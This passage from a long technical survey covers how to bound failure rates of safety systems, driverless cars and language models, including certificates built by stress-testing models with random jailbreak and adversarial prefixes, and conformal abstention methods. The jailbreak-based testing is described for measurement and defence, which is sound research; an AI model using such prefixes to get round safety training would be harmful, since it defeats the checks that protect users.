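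A developer's past successes could justify such a belief, but only weakly. If ten earlier systems built by the same method all met their targets, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting its target, which leaves an 8% chance that it misses. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that somebody has established that the old ones succeeded.

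Some software is very reliable. Cobb and Mills mention an IBM typewriter whose software had been in use by millions of people for more than six years without a reported failure. But testing before the typewriter went on sale could not have shown that its software was this reliable.

### Targets for failure on demand

Many safety systems, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, act only when something else goes wrong. For these, engineers state the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the targets for systems that operate rarely, and the number of independent tests without a failure that would show a rate below each level's upper limit.

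| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The targets cover the whole safety function, including sensors and valves, so the software can account for only part of the allowed failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way. The standard also prescribes stricter development practices at higher levels. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that the standard's users still did not agree on what failure rate those practices demonstrate.

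By then computing had become much cheaper, and running tens of thousands of tests was no longer an obstacle. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Showing a failure rate below one in a million at 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests, which 32 such cores would finish in under eight minutes. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours of real-time operation, at the same confidence, would take 4.61 million hours. The test oracle, the program that checks whether each answer is right, used most of Ashmore's computing time.

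Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 2011 that when tests are plentiful, the main doubts concern the oracle and how realistic the tests are. The lowest failure rate that can be shown depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that no software can be shown to fail less often than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

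### Adding evidence about design

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which combines such evidence with test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, but an engineer who has reviewed a design can rarely defend more than one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The conservative method reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give after the test.

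In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a less strict limit *b*. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*, where a bad system has the best chance of passing. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the system meets the limit are at least

θ/(1 − θ) · ((1 − ε)/(1 − *b*))^*n*.

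With ε at 0.01% and *b* at 0.1%, the testing needed depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean trials for 95% confidence that it is at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The formula without a prior requires 2,995 trials, so good design evidence can cut the test by almost three quarters, while weak evidence gives no saving. (The two kinds of 95% are not the same, though.)

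A complete prior can introduce claims that nobody argued for. Suppose an assessor believes only that the failure rate is 90% likely to be at most 0.01%, and fits an exponential curve to that belief. The curve implies a chance of only one in ten billion that the rate exceeds 0.1%, so testing would seem pointless purely because of the curve's shape. The conservative method instead assigns the remaining 10% of the probability to whichever rates above 0.01% most weaken the assessor's conclusion.

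The design argument has to support a stricter rate than the final claim. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, partly because the developers had to meet SIL 3. If that is the assessor's only belief and 0.1% is also the target, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at 0.1% and 10% just above it. Tests without failures can't be used to distinguish these rates, so confidence stays at 90% however long testing continues.

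The method doesn't make the aviation target practical to test either. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is ten times better than one per billion hours would still need about 830 million hours without a failure.

### The record of a driverless fleet

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure formula to cars. With human drivers, the United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

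Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now almost covered that distance. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five urban areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than it estimates for human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the distance as 271.3 million miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer serious or fatal ones. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes, about three of them serious or fatal.

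| Failure mode | Fleet's rate per million miles | 95% upper bound | Waymo's estimate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.68 | 0.77 | 3.8 |
| Crash with serious or fatal injury | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.21 |

The record is strong evidence on both failure modes. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes using a 32% correction for unreported crashes, but even without it, the human figure would be more than three times the fleet's upper bound.

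A claim about deaths would depend heavily on how it defined the failure mode. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes one death in the federal crash records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Counting that death alone, the upper bound is 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above 1.09. Lowering it to 1.09 would take a total of 435 million miles with no further deaths, or about ten more months at the fleet's recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter. If the failure mode covered only deaths the robotaxi caused, and there were none, the bound would be 1.10.

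Outside researchers have confirmed the direction of the results using data from fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. An average over several cities can hide a worse result in one of them. Clubic reports that the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did in Austin.

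The declared scenario also covers only part of driving. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out motorways, that the cities have almost no snow, and that Waymo cannot adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. The miles go back to 2019, so they span many software releases. Using them as evidence about the current release assumes that it is at least as safe as the earlier ones. IIHS president David Harkey says in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that present data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

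### How far the comparison holds for language models

A language-model service has a large advantage over an aircraft because its operator can test thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli found that their argument does not apply to systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes about 16 days. To show a severe-failure rate below one in a million conversations, an operator needs about 3 million test conversations with no severe failure. If each conversation takes a minute, 1,000 copies would finish in 50 hours.

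Judging the 3 million conversations is harder, since a person spending two minutes on each would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. An automated judge is much faster, but the bound then depends on how many failures it misses. The operator also needs that many realistic conversations, since repeating a smaller set adds little.

Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate testing can show for a language model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even one repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it didn't. Retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input, and the Princeton audit found a large change in ChatGPT's election answers within weeks. An operator can repeat a 50-hour test for each release, but not a year of real use. Salako and Zhao cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that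 carry confidence over from an old system to its replacement, but these require evidence that the replacement is an improvement.

The comparison with language models is weakest on evidence about design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define assurance as justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, say once in a million demands. For conventional critical systems, that justification depends on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment on training examples and cannot inspect its workings in enough detail. For a strict limit, a language-model operator can rarely defend even the 50% row in the table of prior confidence.

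Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put little trust in the model and surround it with guards, simpler components that check its actions and block harmful ones. If the model attempts a harmful action in one conversation in 1,000, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those attempts, the service fails once in a million conversations. This figure holds only if the guard's miss rate was measured on the model's own harmful attempts, because a guard built on a similar model may miss the same cases the model gets wrong.

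Showing that miss rate by testing takes about 3,000 such attempts. If one conversation in 1,000 includes an attempt, collecting them takes about 3 million conversations, as many as testing the whole service directly. The guard reduces the testing needed when engineers can justify relying on it from its design, as they can with the billing assistant's account permissions. No comparably simple check can tell whether the assistant's advice about a disputed charge is correct.

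## Experiments that bound failure over a specified set of prompts

Simple checks can't catch some failures, such as wrong billing advice, so evidence about them has to come from testing the model itself. Since 2024 researchers, many of them at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, have published some of these test results as certificates, which are bounds on the probability of a defined behaviour over a specified distribution of prompts. They write a program that generates prompts at random, send a sample to the model, have a judge label the responses, and publish a confidence interval, usually Clopper–Pearson.

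The program defines the distribution exactly and makes each draw afresh, so the trials are independent by construction. Both properties are hard to get with real users. The method also works on commercial models, because the tester only needs to send prompts and read replies.

### Bias and harmful conversations

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this design called LLMCert-B. Each trial is a pair of prompts that are identical except for a demographic group, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession, and the judge looks for differences between the model's two replies. The prompts came from 250 sentences about professions, varied by gender, and 48 stereotypes, varied by race.

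The program placed a random prefix before each pair. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others were mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training). For open models, the researchers also added numerical noise to the model's internal representation of a jailbreak. They drew 50 prefixes for each sentence and calculated a 95% interval. The table converts their gender results into failure rates for five of the nine models, all now old.

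| Model | Biased pairs, no prefix | Average 95% interval, mixed jailbreak prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0–8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 4–20% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.8% | 17–40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 33–56% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 58–78% |

The models look almost equally good without prefixes, so a plain benchmark would have missed the large differences that the certificates show. The certificates are less informative about the best models. Fifty trials without a failure give an interval from 0 to 7%, so Claude's result is close to the best that the design can produce. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take 367 trials per sentence, all without a failure.

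The intervals are wide because each describes a single sentence. If the draws for different sentences were independent, the 12,500 pairs for each model and prefix type would be enough to estimate the average rate over all 250 sentences to within one percentage point.

The automatic bias detector agreed with people in 76% of cases, so the interval bounds how often the detector reports bias, which may differ from how often people would. The detector counts a refusal as unbiased, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that several models, including Claude, often passed by refusing. They tested Gemini with its safety filters off, so its results do not describe the product customers used.

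C3LLM, presented in 2026, applies the design to whole conversations. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes its graph, in which each point is a question and links join questions with related meanings. C3LLM uses three kinds of distribution: independent draws, paths along the links, and paths that adapt to the conversation so far. Turns within a conversation depend on one another, but each conversation starts afresh, so the conversations can count as independent trials.

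A ChatGPT-based judge decided whether the replies were catastrophic. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier did better than Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1, whose lower bound on the failure rate exceeded 70% in one cybercrime setting. The developers' account gives no sample size or confidence level for that figure. The developers attribute much of Nova Premier's result to built-in guardrails, so the result applies to the whole system rather than the model alone. The rates also depend on which questions the graph includes, and adding milder ones would lower the rates without any change in the models.

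### What 50 samples can settle

Each of these studies needed its own program, and a mistake in it can break the independence that the interval relies on. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed Lumos, a programming language for writing certificates, and used it to rewrite the LLMCert-B and C3LLM tests and add new ones. A Lumos program specifies the graph, the sampling rule, the judge, the number of draws and the confidence level, so other people can inspect the claim and rerun the test.

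One new test used simulated street scenes, 200 per setting, to evaluate two small models that accept images. When Qwen2-VL-7B was asked whether a right turn was possible, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was 78–88% in clear scenes and 3–10% in heavy rain. These intervals are far apart, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe the errors in rain as critical safety failures, which is harder to accept because the test could not produce the dangerous error of approving a turn into a blocked road. The road was clear for the turn in every scene, so the correct answer was always yes. In the example they print, the model was too cautious, advising against the turn because visibility was poor.

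Another test measured how likely two small language models were to reveal private email addresses from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The researchers drew 50 random adversarial prefixes for each of ten base prompts. One of the 95% intervals for Llama-3.2-3B's average probability of a safe reply ran from 0.04 to 0.95, which rules out only that the model almost always or almost never reveals the address.

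The interval is this wide partly because of the formula. For each prompt the researchers calculated a range for the probability of a safe reply, then averaged the ranges and added a margin for sampling. They used the empirical Bernstein method, which handles probabilities as well as yes-or-no results. Even if all 50 prompts give identical results, its margin on each side is

7 · ln(80) / (3 · 49) ≈ 0.21.

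The two margins therefore account for at least 0.42 of the interval's width of 0.91. Variation between prompts and uncertainty about individual prompts account for the rest. Reducing the minimum margin to 0.01 would take about 1,020 prompts.

Clopper–Pearson bounds on yes-or-no results do better when nothing fails, but 50 trials are still few. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all 50, and one that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance. Fifty trials are enough to distinguish Mistral 7B from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the bias test, but not to support a claim that a model fails at most 1% of the time.

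The study's headline result is that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts. This lower bound is an average over the ten base prompts. The bound is 79% for three of them and zero for the other seven. The same method also gives 24% without the adversarial prefixes, so the result is not evidence that the prefixes made Qwen more likely to reveal the addresses.

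The result also depends on how the system chooses its tokens. With one reply per prompt at the default settings, the interval for the probability of a safe reply was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. The averaged interval over Qwen's full range of possible replies was 0.52 to 0.76.

### Variation within one prompt

A test that takes one reply per prompt can estimate the overall failure rate, but it does not show how the failures are spread across prompts. A 10% rate could mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, in which case a customer who asks the same question ten times has a 65% chance of at least one bad answer. It could also mean that one prompt in ten always fails, in which case the customer's chance stays at 10%.

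*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. It used about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at 0 it should nearly always choose the most probable one.

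For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 runs than after three. This was almost inevitable, because each prompt had more chances to fail. It does not mean that the average failure rate measured over three runs is too low.

A more useful result comes from Broadwater's comparison of three definitions of failure, applied to the same 9,000 replies from each of two models.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
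|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful replies and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma often failed to refuse but produced almost no gibberish, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's replies were gibberish. GPT-OSS has the lower failure rate under all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on the definition. Operators worried about harm could reasonably choose a different definition from those worried about useless answers.

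The 9,000 replies come from only 90 prompts, each run 100 times. The 95% margin around Gemma's 19.5% would be 0.8 percentage points if all the replies were independent draws from the wider population of prompts, but about 8 points if each prompt's 100 runs always agreed. Broadwater treats repeated runs as independent only as an approximation. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater calculated intervals by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for similarity between runs of the same prompt.

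Broadwater also converts the rates into expected incidents, such as 19,504 per 100,000 requests for Gemma under the middle definition. An operator could expect that many only if all the requests were risky ones like those in the benchmark.

### Adding up the possible replies

Running a prompt many times only estimates its chance of failure. A tester who can read the model's probability for every possible next token can instead add up the probabilities of whole replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by searching the tree of possible outputs, in which each branch adds one token.

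Suppose a customer asks whether a late fee applies, and the correct answer is yes. At the start, all the probability is undecided, so the chance of failure lies between 0 and 100%. One run of the network gives the probabilities of the first token: 70% for "Yes", 20% for "No" and 10% for everything else. BEAVER always takes the most probable undecided text next, here "Yes". A second run gives a 90% chance that the reply stops there. The complete reply "Yes" therefore has probability 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the judge accepts it.

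The search then moves to "No". A third run gives an 80% chance that the reply stops there, so the complete reply "No" has probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, and the judge rejects it. The remaining 21% belongs to replies the search has not reached. The chance of failure is at least 16%, if all of those replies are acceptable, and at most 37%, if none are.

These bounds hold with certainty, because the search adds exact probabilities and takes no random sample. They are valid whenever the tester stops, and further steps can only narrow them. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that extending the most probable unfinished text first resolves every text above a chosen probability in the fewest network runs of any order. Any method must extend every unfinished text above that threshold, and because a text never becomes more probable as it grows, this order extends only those texts.

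BEAVER tested whether five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would reveal email addresses, write insecure code or continue text in a toxic way, using 300 prompts for each task. It classed a prompt as risky if its chance of failure was above 10%, and as safe otherwise. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled replies, and it used less than a quarter of the computation. But on code, it left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided for each model.

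Wadhwa and colleagues then use BEAVER's proofs about individual prompts to bound the share of risky prompts in the full set with 95% confidence. They drew the 300 prompts at random from combinations of a base request and an adversarial instruction, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER proves risky. For every model, at least 42% of the combinations in the email task are risky. In the toxicity task, the lower bound is 14% for Qwen3-4B and at least 83% for three of the others.

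These published bounds are lower bounds on the share of risky prompts, because they count undecided prompts as not risky. A promise of reliability has to count them as risky. BEAVER proved 142 of 300 toxicity prompts safe for Qwen3-4B. Counting the other 158 as risky gives an upper bound of about 58%, so the true share of risky prompts is between 14% and 58%.

Reply length is the main obstacle. The replies in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, the probability of a 32-token reply is about 3%, but that of a 200-token reply is less than one in a billion. The search would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of such replies to cover a useful share of the total probability.

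Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce even longer outputs. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded the chance of failure only for the short answer that followed. In the code task, 22% of one model's acceptable drafts and 49% of the other's led to a final answer with more than a 10% chance of failure.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree for rare failures. The method favours branches that are probable and that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of known harmful replies. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, so the lower bound holds with certainty even if the guidance is poor. Only the upper bounds are statistical, because they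 come from ordinary sampling and Clopper–Pearson.

With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and gave upper bounds of 4% to 28% on the failure rate. The search by Nazeri and colleagues gave lower bounds of at most about 1.3 in a million. For the prompt with the highest lower bound, the upper bound was 10%, about 75,000 times higher. The search can therefore prove that a model can fail on a prompt even when sampling finds no failures, but a supplier who promises a low failure rate needs a low upper bound.

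### Prompts that match nobody's use

Even a correctly calculated interval applies only to the distribution the cases were drawn from. LaVoie and colleagues, whose translation program succeeded in all 604 cases, limit their 0.495% bound on the failure rate to their own mixture of cases. That mixture uses four language models in equal parts, which few engineers would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the checker on its first attempt in 83% of cases, while the other three models did so in 39% to 42%.

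LaVoie and colleagues used all 151 prompts in a benchmark, rather than a random sample from a larger population. Their bound applies to future requests only if the benchmark represents those requests as well as a random sample of them would.

The result also depends on how many rounds of repair the operator allows. With only two rounds, 34 of the 604 cases (5.6%) would have failed.

The certificate experiments use sound sampling but unusual prompts. Customers don't put random tokens or mixtures of jailbreaks in front of their questions, and attackers who already have a prefix that works don't draw prefixes at random. The certificates are most useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for proving that a weakness is common within a known set of prompts.

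They provide very little evidence about overall reliability in use. Suppose a share *w* of an operator's traffic follows the tested distribution, where the failure rate lies between *L* and *U*. With no evidence about the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from

*wL* to *wU* + (1 − *w*).

For GPT-3.5 with mixed jailbreak prefixes, the bounds on the failure rate are *L* = 33% and *U* = 56%. If one request in 1,000 has such a prefix and nothing is known about the other 999, the overall failure rate lies between 0.03% and 99.96%. An operator can narrow that range by applying the same four steps to ordinary requests, drawn at random from the service's records instead of written by a program.

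## Systems adjusted to keep errors below a target

If a test on ordinary requests gives too high a bound on the failure rate, the operator can change the service instead of giving up the claim. The simplest change is to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Conformal methods use labelled cases to decide how many answers to withhold, and they work with any model.

### Choosing when to abstain

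*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses a conformal method to decide when a model should say "I don't know". The model answers once at temperature 0, then ten more times with more randomness, and the first answer's score is the number of later answers that agree with it. Low agreement suggests a guess, but high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

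The next step is to collect *n* calibration cases, which are questions with known correct answers. The operator then picks the lowest score threshold for which

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *k* is the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at that threshold, and α is the target error rate. In use, the system answers only when the score reaches the threshold. With 199 labelled billing questions and a target of 5%, the formula allows nine wrong answers.

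The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling past and future cases wouldn't change their joint distribution. It starts with the lowest threshold that would let through at most ten wrong answers from 200 questions, the original 199 plus the next customer's. That threshold doesn't depend on the order of the questions, and the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200. The chance of letting through a wrong answer to it is therefore at most 10/200, or 5%. The operator's threshold is at least as strict, because it lets through at most nine wrong answers from the 199 and so at most ten from the 200. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into refusals, so the 5% limit still holds.

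This 5% is an average over possible calibration samples, with no separate confidence level. If no scores are tied, about one in 20 samples of 199 will give a threshold with a true error rate above 7.8%. An operator who wants 95% confidence can instead require a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate of at most 5%, which allows four wrong answers rather than nine.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro, an early Google model, on questions about people's schedules, with a target error rate of 10%. With 3,200 calibration cases, the system answered wrongly in 8.2% of cases and abstained in 11.7%. When the score was the probability the model assigned to its own answer, the error rate was similar (8.4%), but the system abstained in 21.9% of cases. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the system abstains more often. The researchers also used Gemini Pro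 to check answers against the correct ones, and they estimate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, and withholding all of it discards the true ones too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a system that removes only the doubtful parts. The system splits a reply from GPT-4 into separate claims and scores each by how often it recurs in five other replies to the same prompt. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest.

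Each calibration reply has a lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. The method sorts these values and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of calibration replies and α is the target error rate. With 25 replies and a 20% target, this is the 21st value. A new reply's value is equally likely to take any of 26 places in the order, so the probability that it is no higher than the 21st is at least 21/26, or 81%.

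On short biographies, filtering raised the share of replies without a false claim from about 25% to 80% and removed about half the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims. The remaining text can lack detail. GPT-4's biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his exile, his party and his historical research, but the filtered version gave little more than his occupation, his region and the years of his birth and death.

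The guarantee assumes that merging the remaining claims adds no new ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model may invent claims when it rewrites those that remain. It proposes favouring complete replies that are more likely to be reliable, so no rewriting is needed.

### Three different promises

Both 2024 methods limit the error rate over all cases, and they count a refusal or an empty reply as a success. Customers may assume that the promise covers the answers they receive, or people like them. In this hypothetical example, a billing assistant refuses half of 1,000 questions:

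| Language | Questions | Answers | Wrong answers | Errors per question | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 440 | 20 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 200 | 60 | 30 | 15% | 50% |
| Both | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 5% | 10% |

The assistant meets a 5% target over all questions, but one answer in ten is wrong, and so is every second answer in Spanish.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives methods for limiting the error rate either over all cases, including those the system declines to answer, or among only the cases it answers. Bai and Jin recommend the rate over all cases when an organisation has a fixed limit on total harm, and the rate among answers when people will rely on each one, as when a clinician receives a radiology report written by a model. By that reasoning, a billing service should promise a limit on the error rate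 among its answers.

A stricter confidence threshold can raise the error rate among the answers a system gives, because it can remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) shows that answering only when the model is confident does not, in general, guarantee a limit on that rate.

One solution is to test the thresholds in order, from the strictest to the loosest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates an upper bound on the error rate among answers at each threshold and stops at the first bound above the target. The procedure can select a threshold that breaks the target only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold it tests. The chance of this is no more than the error probability of a single test, so the procedure needs no correction for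 testing many thresholds. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, a threshold needs at least 59 calibration cases with scores above it to pass a Clopper–Pearson test.

Several systems apply this kind of guarantee to automated judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limits errors among the verdicts its judge accepts. It tries a second evaluation method on uncertain cases before abstaining, which produces more verdicts than abstaining immediately. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits errors among accepted verdicts, for judges that compare two answers, but it has no second method. *LEC* (2025) argues that high-confidence bounds are often too cautious, so it controls the expected error rate instead and accepts more answers.

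A guarantee for each group requires calibrating each group separately. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a different threshold for each group, such as a type of medical question. Small groups get stricter thresholds and lose more true claims. Under the abstention formula with a 5% target, a group with fewer than 19 labelled cases gets no answers, because even with no errors the formula gives 1/(*n* + 1), which is above 5%.

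A guarantee for a narrower group of prompts is more specific, but the operator can't narrow the group to a single prompt. Noh and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each document is infeasible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that a system with a guarantee on average can still miss the target on hard prompts.

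### The price in refusals

A system that always refuses meets any error target. Kotte calculates the fewest refusals that could meet a target for errors among answers. Suppose the model would be wrong in a share μ of cases if it answered all of them, and the system refuses a share *a*. At best, every refused case would have been an error, so the error rate among answers is (μ − *a*)/(1 − *a*). Keeping this at or below α requires

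*a* ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A model with 72 billion parameters had a 24% error rate when extracting names from news text. To bring this down to 10%, the system must refuse at least 15.6% of cases. For a smaller model with a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%. Real systems refuse more than the minimum because their scores don't separate right from wrong answers perfectly. (A promise of 10% over all cases is slightly cheaper, with a minimum of μ − α, or 14% for the larger model.)

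Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) found a similar problem in systems that filter claims. The usual measure counts an empty reply as factual, so they also measured how many replies still contained any claims, and whether those claims were enough to answer the question. At strict targets, many replies contained too little to be useful. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports the same trade-off between errors and refusals for models that process images. Error rates should therefore be published with refusal rates.

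### Changing users and severe outcomes

These guarantees can fail when the cases in use differ from the calibration cases. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Chen and colleagues found that adding misleading material to the input could also break the guarantee.

Researchers have proposed several partial remedies. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases whose prompts resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of groups if a classifier can reliably estimate each case's group. Reweighting can't help with a kind of question that is missing from the calibration data. An operator who soon learns which answers were wrong can also keep adjusting the threshold.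 In Kotte's tests, this reduced violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it fixed none of the 14 failed transfers.

A system can also have a low average level of harm and still give a few very harmful replies. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) limits the average severity of the worst replies, such as the most toxic 10%. The system redraws a reply until its automatic toxicity score falls below a threshold calibrated against human ratings. The experiments, on Llama 2, used a second toxicity program instead of human raters. All three versions of the method met their targets. The version that needed the fewest redraws has a guarantee that is only approximate for finite samples, while the guarantees for the other two hold at any sample size.

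The average over the worst 10% of replies is useful when failures differ in severity. If each reply either fails or succeeds, and fewer than 10% fail, this average is just ten times the failure rate.

### Keeping a system on its subject

An attacker's prompts need not resemble any calibration set. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give a bound that holds for every prompt. Their system combines a large model *L* with a small guide model *G*, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. *L* proposes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*, and the system accepts it only if

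*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the reply and *k* sets how strict the test is. *G* calculates the probability of the reply without seeing the prompt. If the reply fails the test, *L* proposes another, and the system refuses after *T* failed attempts. The probability that the whole system *M* produces *y* is then at most

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

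The proof starts with a single attempt. The system produces *y* with probability *L*(*y* | *x*) if *y* passes the test, and with probability 0 if it doesn't. In both cases the probability is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), and making *T* attempts increases it by at most a factor of *T*. The resulting limit doesn't depend on *x*, so no prompt can raise it.

Suppose *k* is 5 and *T* is 1, and a medical assistant's large model proposes 20 tokens of advice on tax fraud. If *G* gives each token a probability of about 2^−10, the limit on the probability of that reply is 2^−100, or about 10^−30. If *G* gives each token of a medical reply a probability of 2^−3, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

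The bound applies to each forbidden reply separately, and there may be very many of them. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. Under this limit, any single forbidden reply could occur up to about 0.3 times a year, but 1,000 forbidden replies could together occur up to about 315 times a year. Limiting the total would require adding the bounds for all forbidden replies, and nobody can list them all. The researchers instead checked the limit on a finite set of off-topic texts.

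In the researchers' medical test, a limit of 10^−5 for every text in that set made the system refuse 15% of legitimate replies. On a medical benchmark, the large model alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when correct answers counted only if the system also accepted them under this limit, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10.

An on-topic reply can still be wrong. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year", which may be correct for a question about tax returns but is bad advice about how often to shower. *G* is given only the reply, not the question, and it may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

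### Checkers that vote

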